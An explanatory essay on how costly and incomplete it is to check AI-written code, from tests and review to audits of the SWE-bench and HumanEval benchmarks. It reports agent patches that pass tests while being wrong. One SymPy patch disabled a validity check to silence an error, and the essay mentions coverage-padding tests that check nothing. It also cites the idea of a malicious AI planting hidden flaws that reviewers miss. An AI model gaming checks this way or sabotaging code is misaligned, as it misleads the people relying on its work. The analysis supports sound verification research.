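# The Cost of Checking AI-Written Software

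## Checking software, and the claim that it is cheap

Software verification means finding out whether software does what people want, by running it, reading it or proving facts about it. Its cost includes human time, machine time, delay and the repair of whatever fails. Programmers have always done this work, but AI tools have made it a larger part of their job. A coding assistant suggests code while a person writes. A coding agent takes a whole task, edits files, runs commands and returns a finished change. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes almost all the code for the company's alignment research, which people mostly wrote by hand at the start of 2025. People don't read any faster than before, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review*, so the slow step is now for a person to become confident that a change is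 right.

Checking also matters to an argument about AI safety. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval: people grade or compare outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they approve. This works only as far as people can tell good work from bad. One answer is to use approval only for work that people can verify cheaply and in time. Software is the usual example, since anyone can run a program and see what happens. Whether software is a good example depends on how much checking it costs, which faults checking misses and how late those faults appear.

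### One change, from request to release

Suppose a calendar library, shared code that other programs use to calculate dates, has a fault. A user asks it to add one month to 31 January 2027 and gets 3 March. The user describes the problem in an issue, a public report on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code.

The issue is the beginning of a specification, a statement (written or merely understood) of what the software should do. The user plainly doesn't want 3 March, but the issue doesn't specify whether the answer should be 28 February or an error message. A maintainer, one of the people who are responsible for the project and decide what goes into it, has to choose. A machine can't check that choice, because the only thing to compare it with is what people want. If the maintainer chooses badly, the mistake may show only after release, when somebody's invoices carry the wrong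 due date. Many requests are vaguer than this one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the people who ask for software often rely on the engineer's intuition and experience to fill in the rest.

Next, a programmer or a coding agent writes a patch, a set of edits to the existing code, which may be very short. Brand and Denain studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, which grades an AI system by whether its patch passes the project's tests. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and the human fixes in that group changed five lines on average. They judged that another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and those fixes changed 14 lines on average. Some checking takes the patch's author almost no effort, because code with a grammatical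 error usually fails within seconds.

The next step is to run the tests. A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here the input is 31 January 2027 and the expected result is 28 February 2027. Whatever decides if an output is right is called the test oracle, which can be an expected value like this one, a reference program or a person. The new test should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. The project's test suite, meaning all the tests it runs on a change, also includes older tests that passed before the patch and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified grades patches with both kinds, called fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. For a small library, a machine can run the whole suite in minutes and catch any mistake the tests cover.

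The author now submits the patch as a pull request, which is a request for the project to review and accept it. In code review, another person or a program reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. At Google, a satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, though the change also needs approval on three separate counts, including correctness and comprehension. Under Google's guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, developers should already have tested their own work. The reviewer considers the overall design, whether the change does what its author intended, whether that intention is good for users, and whether this is a good time to add the feature. A person has to judge these questions, which takes longer than a check by a program. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* allows at most one business day for a response,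 and a busy project may have a queue.

Studies from 2013 to 2015, summarized in Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review*, found that only 14% to 25% of review comments pointed out functional defects, and that about three quarters of the problems fixed in review concerned how easy the code was to read and change. These figures predate coding agents, but they give a fair idea of what people designed code review to do.

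If the reviewer approves the patch, a maintainer merges it into the project's main code, and a later release carries it to users. Suppose the author had written that February always has 28 days, and a tired reviewer approved the patch because the test with the 2027 date passed. The project would then have a latent defect, a fault in accepted code that has not yet shown itself. It would stay hidden until somebody added a month to 31 January 2028 and got 28 February instead of 29 February. By then the author might have forgotten the patch, and other programs might depend on it.

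Upkeep has no fixed end. Someone will eventually want the library to handle another calendar, and will have to understand the patch before changing it. Maintainability is how easily people can understand and change code. If an agent pasted the same table of month lengths into three files, the code would pass every test, but a programmer who later corrected one copy might overlook the other two.

### Why software looks like the easy case

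The argument for relying on people's approval of software assumes that they can trust their approval where they can check results, that they can check code by running it, and that software is a large share of valuable work. If all three assumptions hold, people can safely direct AI systems that program much better than they do, just as a client who can't build a bridge can still see that it carries traffic.

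The best-known statement of the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation is Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. Some of the support is formal, since most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that it can't quickly solve. The rest comes from ordinary life, where shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge their staff with a small fraction of the effort the jobs take.

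Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and its four reviews take about 12 hours together, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, and agreement does not show that either committee was right. Still, the result shows that brief checking can pick up some signal.

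Leike wanted AI systems to do alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) and people to evaluate it. By Leike's account, most of the daily work in that field is ordinary machine learning: looking at data, writing code, training models, and reading plots. The premise about software's share of valuable work therefore matters especially here, because if code takes little effort to check, so does a good part of the research meant to make later AI systems safe.

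Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, connected the principle to training. Wei's software example is Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei grants that reading code to check it is tedious. The remedy is to pay in advance: once someone has written test cases with ample coverage, checking each new attempt is quick. Verifier's law then states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

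- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, beyond merely passing or failing them.

Code with a good test suite does well on this list. A computer can restore a fresh copy of the project after every attempt and run thousands of attempts side by side. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, likewise asks for an environment that is resettable, efficient and able to give rewards. The tests that let people check code therefore also help AI systems quickly get better at writing it. On this view, software is where AI will be strongest and where human approval will stay sound the longest.

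### The dispute over the general principle

Wei and Leike both put limits on the claim. Wei concedes that for some data-processing programs, understanding and verifying someone else's code takes as long as writing the program oneself. Leike goes further, arguing that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Reviewers also can't safely test code by running it if running it could do harm. If they must first read the code for traps, they might do better to rewrite it from scratch. Leike cites Rice's theorem, a result on the limits of analyzing programs, as a reason to doubt that checking such code is easier than writing it.

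The alignment researcher John Wentworth has held since 2022 that verification is not easier in general. On this view, the appeal to P and NP is nearly circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture is only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

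One good reply is that a client who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to accept an arbitrary one. If the program is too complicated to judge, the client can send it back and ask for a simpler version, as code reviewers do every day. The reply also covers many hidden faults, because a bug that is hard to find is often easy to confirm once somebody points it out and makes the program fail. The reply doesn't hold when the code looks simple but isn't, or when nobody points out the fault.

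A later and more practical objection concerns that gap. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) disagrees with Paul Christiano, a researcher who thinks verification is usually easy enough to make delegation work. Wentworth suggests that a household object, if researched thoroughly, will usually turn out to be bad in some way that the buyer never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know what to look for, makers have little reason to fix it. A comment below the essay applies the point to software, using the example of a client who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor and needs to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle check both, but specifying what the client wants precisely enough for the tool may take as much work as writing the code, and the client may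 not understand what they want that well.

The halting example mostly doesn't apply to everyday delegated programming, because the person delegating can send back any code that is unclear. The household goods example is harder to answer, because people don't send back a product for faults they haven't noticed. Unnoticed faults are also a problem for Wei's Instagram example. A layperson can see that a photograph has appeared on the page, but not whether strangers can open private photographs or whether the next engineer will be able to change the upload code without breaking it.

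### Five questions inside "this code is good"

"Is the code good?" contains at least five questions, which cost different amounts to answer. Much of the dispute comes from treating them as one.

| Question | What a machine can settle in minutes | What needs a person, or time |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do the task? | Whether it gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Whether those tests express what the requester wanted |
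| Does it leave the rest working? | Whether the older tests still pass | Faults in behavior that no test covers |
| Is it secure? | Whether it contains known dangerous patterns | Whether an attacker can find a new way in |
| Can others maintain it? | Formatting and some duplicated code | Whether a newcomer can understand it and change it |
| Was it the right thing to build? | Almost nothing | The maintainer's judgment, and later the users' |

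Security differs from the others because it involves an opponent. A test of the calendar library tries the dates its author thought of, but an attacker looks for an input that nobody thought of. A successful attack shows at once that a program is insecure. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the program is secure, because attackers may need years to find such an input or may never look.

Osmani observes that coding agents have made it harder for reviewers to judge whether a change was worth building. When a person writes code, somebody has at least thought about why, and the reviewer checks that thinking. An agent may also reason at length, but its reasoning concerns how to carry out the task, not whether the task made sense, and the tools usually discard it when they produce the patch. The reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose. Osmani thinks much of this could be fixed by having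 the agent record what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out, and attaching the record to the pull request. The change would then take less effort to read, but a person would still have to decide whether the project should have the feature.

Not every change needs a full answer to all five questions. Osmani would base the effort on what happens when the code breaks, how long it will be in use and how many people must understand it. Real tests and a light reading may be enough for a prototype with no users, since nobody will maintain it and a failure hurts no one. The same light check on a payment system would be reckless. A measured cost of checking therefore means little unless we know which questions the checker tried to answer, and for what kind of software.

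Wei's five properties fit the task and the older tests well, but fit the other questions badly. Engineers disagree about what makes code maintainable, and the evidence builds up over months, one change at a time. If verifier's law is right, AI systems trained on quick checks should improve faster at passing tests than at writing code that is secure, easy to maintain and worth having.

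## What tests and code reading can and cannot establish

The new test for the calendar library used a date in 2027, so it missed the leap-year fault. Testers can add a date in 2028, but for most programs they cannot try every input.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The computer would carry out only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right.

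This is slightly too strong, because tests can sometimes show that a function has no bugs. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has few possible inputs, a computer can try them all. Tests can also complete a proof. If a programmer proves that a function is right for a whole group of inputs whenever it is right for one of them, one test per group is enough. The calendar library is a favorable case because the Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days. A computer can quickly add one month to every date in that cycle, which would settle whether the function is right if somebody could supply 146,097 correct answers to compare with.

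### Where the right answers come from

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They note that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but none of those advances helped to check the outputs.

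The most complete oracle is a formal specification, which a tool can use to work out whether an output is acceptable, but programmers seldom write one. Comparing the program with an older version is a good way to catch accidental changes, but it doesn't help when the old version is wrong. An easier substitute for a specification is a relation that must hold between input and output. For example, adding a month to any date in January should give a date in February. A computer can check this without being given the right answer. For 31 January, the check would reject 3 March but accept 12 February, which is also wrong. Some relations that sound just as obvious are false, such as the rule that adding one month twice gives the same date as adding two months at once. If the maintainer has chosen 28 February as one month after 31 January, the first gives 28 March and the second gives 31 March.

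Programmers can recognize a crash as a fault without a specification, because a crash is nearly always a fault. They use a method called fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and reports the ones that crash it. Fuzzing is good at finding some security holes, but it does not detect errors that leave the program running, such as a wrong due date on an invoice.

If no automatic oracle is available, a person has to judge each output. Barr and colleagues describe reducing this effort by giving the person fewer and shorter tests and by making each test easier to understand. Automatically generated inputs are often nonsense, and a tester has to work out what situation they represent before judging the result. In work that the survey covers, Afshan and colleagues generated test strings that looked more like real language, and people evaluated them faster and more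 accurately.

Wayne writes that tests can miss bugs but don't raise false alarms, which is true only if the expected results are right. If the maintainer wanted an error message for 31 January and the test expects 28 February, the test will reject correct code. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as useful aids that sometimes point to the wrong decision. A coding agent that writes both a patch and its tests can put the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will then pass.

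### Measuring the strength of a test suite

Nobody can count the faults that a test suite would miss, so programmers instead measure coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. It is usually counted in lines or in branches (the alternative paths at each decision). Low coverage is informative because tests cannot find a fault in a line they never run. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would catch faults. For example, a calendar function that looks up the length of each month in a table may have only five lines, and a single test with a 2027 date may run them all. Coverage is then 100%, but the function still gives the wrong length for February in leap years because nobody wrote the code to handle them.

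Coverage also doesn't measure the oracle, which is the expected result a test checks against. If someone deleted the expected result from every test, coverage would stay the same because the tests would still run the same code. An agent that has to raise coverage can therefore do it with tests that check nothing. Yet coverage is the usual measure of test quality, according to UKRI's *Explorative Test Oracle Generation*, a project description from Britain's public research funder.

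Mutation testing can expose such tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the test suite on every copy. It might change a 31 to a 30, or "less than" to "less than or equal to". The suite has caught the error if any test fails. If they all pass, the suite may have a gap, and the altered code shows the programmer where. If the calendar library had only the 2027 test, the tool could shorten April by a day and that test would still pass.

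The share of errors caught is a better measure than coverage, but it takes more work to measure. Running a two-minute suite on 1,000 altered copies takes about 33 hours of machine time, although many computers can share the work. People also have to inspect the copies that passed, because some alterations don't change what the program does. The tool can also alter only code that exists, so a suite that tests every month of 2027 could catch every error in the table and still pass a library that has no leap-year rule.

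### How much a clean record proves

Random samples of real use give a different kind of evidence, an upper bound on the failure rate. If a program fails on a fraction f of the requests it receives, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

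After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 runs aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three million clean runs.

The calculation assumes that the program doesn't change, that somebody notices every failure and that future requests resemble past ones. The leap-year fault violates the last assumption. In 2027 few customers would ask about January 2028, so 1,000 requests made that year could easily all succeed. But on 29, 30 and 31 January 2028, every request to add one month to the current date would fail.

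Hand-picked tests don't give even the 3/n bound. If a programmer writes 1,000 tests, the share that fail has no fixed relation to the share of real requests that fail. If all the tests use dates in 2027, they provide very little evidence about leap years. Programmers and coding agents also correct their code until the tests pass, sometimes over many attempts. A clean result then partly reflects those corrections, and the code may still fail on other inputs. Hand-picked tests are still often better than random requests for finding faults. A tester who thinks of leap years can use one test to find a fault that random requests might not reveal for a year.

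For some software, even millions of clean runs are far too few to show that it is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the acceptable chance of failure was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight will run for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. To see one failure, testers would on average have to run a single copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

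They found no way around this in the statistical methods of the time. Some engineers hoped to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improved as they removed bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough, and testers would need about 340,000 years to run into the last bug.

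Some engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, then used the output that most versions agreed on. This works well if the versions fail independently, since two of them will then rarely be wrong at the same time. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programs from the same AI model may well be even less independent, since they come from the same training.

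Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system gets only one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 days. Most ordinary software doesn't need to meet that standard. One wrong answer in a million may be acceptable for a calendar library, and correctly answering three million representative requests with known answers would be enough to show that it meets that rate.

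### What reading adds

Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the program, because someone who sees how it works can reason about all its inputs at once, while testers who treat it as a closed box can only sample its behavior. For example, a reader who finds a table that gives February 28 days, and no code that mentions leap years, can tell without running the program that it is wrong for every leap year.

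How much a reader can establish depends on the code's structure and length. Dijkstra proved the correctness of a two-line loop that searches a sequence for the first value with a given property, and he confessed that it infuriated him how much longer the proof was than the loop. Programmers normally skip such proofs and trust constructions they recognize, which Dijkstra described as unconsciously appealing to a theorem they once convinced themselves was true. This makes reading quick, but it also lets through code that looks familiar and differs in one detail. Reviewers have reason to be careful with AI-written code because AI systems learn from existing code and often produce familiar-looking constructions.

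Small doubts about the parts of a program also add up to a large doubt about the whole. A reviewer who is 99% sure of each of 100 functions should be only about 37% sure that all of them are right, because the probabilities multiply if errors are independent. Dijkstra warned that people wrongly assume they can do a thousand times what they can do once. A reviewer who can vouch for 20 lines may be unable to vouch for 20,000, however much time the project allows.

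### What Rice's theorem rules out

A program can do some of the reading, but Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits what it can establish. Informally, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless that property is true of all programs or of none.

Møller and Schwartzbach (2025) use a short example in *Static Program Analysis* to show that no analyzer can always determine whether a variable keeps the same value. Suppose that one could. Someone could then give it a program that sets x to 17, runs a second program, and changes x to 18 if the second program finishes. The value stays at 17 only if the second program runs forever, so the analyzer could determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that, even among programs that always halt, no analyzer can always determine whether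 a program may fail.

Short programs can also be hard to check in practice. One example program reads three whole numbers and reports whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether it could ever report "true" was an open problem from 1954 to 2019, and finding the answer took over a million hours of computing.

The theorem mostly doesn't apply to everyday code review, because it concerns a single method that must give a definite yes or no for every possible program. Programmers can build analyzers that sometimes return "maybe" but never miss an error of a certain kind. In another of Møller and Schwartzbach's examples, a short C program contains several memory errors that occur only when its argument count is exactly 42. Tests would probably miss them, but an approximate analysis could find many of them without running the program.

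The drawback is false alarms, which people have to investigate. Møller and Schwartzbach observe that nobody will use a bug-finding tool that raises too many. A project can also refuse any code that its tools can't reach a verdict on, and formal proof gets around Rice's theorem in a similar way. Leike cited the theorem in connection with code that might be malicious. Refusing is harder to avoid there because a saboteur can deliberately write the kind of program that a tool or reader can't reach a verdict on, so a cautious project would also have to turn away some code written in good faith.

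### When AI saves time on a single task

Because checking is never complete, programmers have to decide how much of it is worth doing. A simple model gives an upper limit for one task. Let h be the time the task takes by hand, s the time to instruct the AI and wait for the result, c the time to check the result, and p the chance that the result is usable. The programmer always spends s + c. If the result is unusable, which has a chance of 1 − p, the programmer also spends h on doing the task by hand. The expected total is s + c + (1 − p) × h. This is less than h, so that AI saves time, when

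s + c < p × h.

The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative. Suppose the task takes 60 minutes by hand, instructing and waiting take 10 minutes, and half of the results are usable. Then p × h is 30 minutes, and checking must take less than 20 minutes. Now suppose each task given to the AI also has a 5% chance that the check misses a defect that later takes up 300 minutes. The expected loss is 15 minutes, which leaves 5 minutes for checking.

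| Chance that the result is usable | Longest check that still saves time | The same, with a 5% chance of a missed defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 70% | 32 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 29 minutes |

Even if every result were usable, checking could take at most 50 minutes. This is a problem for the data-processing programs Wei mentions, where understanding someone else's code takes as long as writing it. A programmer who insists on fully understanding such code can't save time by delegating it.

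Good tests increase the time a programmer can spend reading each result. If a test suite rejected every unusable result without taking any human time, the programmer would have to read only the usable ones. In the 50% case, ignoring missed defects, each reading could then take up to 40 minutes instead of 20.

More careful checking should also make missed defects less likely. If a missed defect would take up 300 minutes, an extra minute of checking is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of missing one by more than a third of a percentage point. If a defect in a payment system would take up 30,000 minutes, the reduction can be a hundredth as large. However, the programmer notices the extra minute today, while the defect may show up months later and fall to somebody else. A programmer who counts only today's time will think a 15-minute check is worthwhile when the true limit is 5 minutes.

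The model understates the benefit of using AI in some ways. It assigns no value to an unusable result, though a programmer may be able to repair it quickly, and it counts waiting as lost time, though the programmer can do other work meanwhile.

### Where people check when AI does several steps

When the AI fails a task, the programmer can ask it to try again instead of doing the task by hand. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the task takes 1/p attempts on average, for a total of (s + c)/p, which is less than h under the same condition as before. In practice a second attempt is probably less likely to succeed, because tasks the AI has already failed tend to be harder.

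*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) extends this retry model to work with several steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. In a chain, AI does several neighboring steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question and has AI find the data, analyze them and draft a report. The data scientist then checks the report and presents it, without anyone looking at the data or the analysis separately.

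When a person checks only the end of a chain of steps done by AI, the expected human time is the time to request and check one attempt, divided by the chance that every step succeeds. Adding a step doesn't add checking to an attempt, but it makes the attempt more likely to fail. Suppose that requesting and checking take 10 minutes and that AI succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time. Checking every step separately takes about 33 minutes on average, and checking only the end takes about 14. If AI succeeds at each step only half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the end takes 80. The two methods take the same time when the success rate per step is about 58%.

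Chaining can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does faster. Suppose a person needs 5 minutes for a step, while AI has a 95% success rate but needs 10 minutes of requesting and checking per attempt. On its own, the step should stay with the person. Now suppose AI does the next step anyway, with a 90% success rate and the same 10 minutes per attempt. If the person does the first step and AI does the second, the two steps take about 16 minutes on average. If AI does both in a chain, they take less than 12, because the person checks only once.

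On this model, as AI becomes more reliable, people leave more steps between checks. The change may be sudden, since a small improvement in reliability can make a much longer chain of steps worthwhile. The checker also needs only enough skill to request and judge the last step. This saves money, but it may leave nobody able to recognize a mistake in the earlier steps.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI this way. Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of occupations with Anthropic's data on AI use. They found that the steps done by AI tend to be adjacent, and that AI does less of the work in occupations whose AI-suitable steps are scattered. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps, so the result depends partly on how accurately it ordered them. The data also don't show whether one check at the end was enough.

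In the model, as in weak-link models of whole firms, one bad step spoils the product. AI repeats the chain of steps until it succeeds, and the model assumes that the person always recognizes success. That assumption often fails for software. A coding agent may read an issue, write a patch, write the tests and submit a pull request. If it misreads the issue, its tests will probably fit the misreading, and the reviewer will receive a pull request that passes all its tests.

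Adding missed defects to the three-step example can reverse the result. Suppose that skipping the check on either of the first two steps adds a 5% chance of missing a defect, and that each missed defect takes 300 minutes to deal with. Skipping both checks then adds an expected loss of 30 minutes, while chaining saves only about 20. If most of the risk comes from the agent misreading the issue, the programmer can keep most of the chain and check the agent's interpretation before it writes any code, which would take about 10 minutes in this example.

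## Audits of benchmark tests: code that passes and is wrong

ChatGPT once wrote a short function that takes two lists of numbers and should return the numbers they share, without repeats and in increasing order. This simplified version has the same fault:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The middle line finds the shared numbers and sorts them. The last line needlessly turns the sorted list into a set, and Python sets don't preserve order. The function still gives the right answer on the first three pairs of lists below.

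| First list | Second list | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The standard version of Python places a whole number in a small set according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1. The function would pass even a thousand tests if all the shared numbers in them were between 0 and 7.

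The example comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), an audit of HumanEval. This benchmark of 164 short Python tasks was then widely used to compare AI models. The function passed HumanEval's tests, including the three in the table. To find such cases, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that used ChatGPT to write about 30 inputs for each task, altered them automatically to make about 1,000 more, and compared the code's output on each input with that of a reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its solutions that passed the original tests was wrong.

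Which tests were used mattered more than how many. When Liu and colleagues kept only about 11 tests per task, chosen to preserve coverage, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. About 14 tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, lowered its score to 78.7%, close to the result with all 764. This supports the view that coverage is weak evidence and suggests that AI models tend to fail on the same inputs.

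Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date-checking function that rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the benchmark's own tests had exposed that error.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

HumanEval's tasks are single functions written for the benchmark. SWE-bench, which appeared later in 2023, takes its tasks from pull requests that maintainers of 12 Python projects had merged. Each pull request resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests or the human fix, which serves as the reference patch.

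When the agent submits its patch, the benchmark adds the tests from the original pull request and runs them. A small program called a parser then extracts each test's result from the log. If the patch passes all the listed tests, both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass, it counts as correct without anyone reading it.

Wrong patches can pass the benchmark in several ways. The developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to think of the mistakes other solutions might contain. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something that the project tests in another file. The parser can also misread the log.

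To improve the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them in 2024, with three engineers per task. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were chosen from those with clear issue descriptions and suitable tests. The review mostly dealt with tests that were too strict. Missing tests are much harder for a reviewer to notice.

### Passing patches that were wrong

In an early audit, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (*SWE-Bench+*, 2024) examined 251 patches that had passed the tests of the full SWE-bench, all written by one agent running on GPT-4. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human fix. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions from the fix. These 78 patches were 31% of the total.

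For another 33%, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Aleithan and colleagues counted those patches as suspicious too, and removing both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. (They also give 5.49%, apparently because that figure keeps 35 patches they had not examined.) Brand and Denain object that real bug reports often suggest a fix. The objection is sound when the question is whether passing code is right, because a copied solution can still be correct. The 31% is the relevant figure for that question, though it may be slightly too high, since a patch can fix a fault by changing a different file.

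Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, replaced much of the reading with tests. They first took 877 patches by three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's tests on them, instead of only the test files that the benchmark uses. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes the data of a user's visit, and Django's existing function could no longer decode the result. The benchmark missed the error because the test for that function was in a file it didn't run.

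They then built a tool called PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that show where the agent's patch and the human patch behave differently. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. A difference isn't always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

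One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that in a certain mode, creating a point with ordinary coordinates produced an error message about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The message disappeared and the tests passed, but the library would now accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

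From the inspected sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. The estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Most of that range comes from the oracle problem, where the tool found an input on which two patches behaved differently but the issue didn't specify the correct behavior.

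Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to generate additional tests for each task. They ran these tests on both the human patch and the agents' patches, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 failed the new ones. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test removed values from both variables, and a patch that passed it raised an error when only one variable had a missing value.

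They also found errors in the parser. For example, when a test's log ran over two lines, the parser could mistake a comment for the test's name. Correcting the parser changed the list of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing. Better tests would not have prevented these parsing errors. With both corrections, the leading agent's score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

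*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a later, much more thorough study with the same lead author. The team collected 11,041 passing patches by the 30 best agents on the benchmark's public ranking at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write tests for untested code near the patch. They then used a form of mutation testing in which GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

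In one Django task, agents had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a number as the password. A strict reviewer would call this a bug, but a more lenient one might reply that the request, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

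The audits of SWE-bench Verified give very different answers to what looks like the same question.

| Check applied to passing patches | Patches | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, by Aleithan and colleagues | 112 | 22% |
| All the developers' tests, by Wang and colleagues | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff with inspection of a sample | 877 | 11% to 31%, estimated |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
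| SWE-ABS's added tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |

UTBoost and SWE-ABS tested the same 11,041 patches, so the agents don't explain the difference in their results. In this comparison, UTBoost strengthened the tests for 10 tasks and SWE-ABS strengthened them for 251. The share of patches that an audit finds to be wrong therefore depends heavily on how thorough the audit is. A low share may only mean that the audit missed most of the faults, so a high share is more informative, provided that the new tests are correct.

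### Tests that reject correct patches

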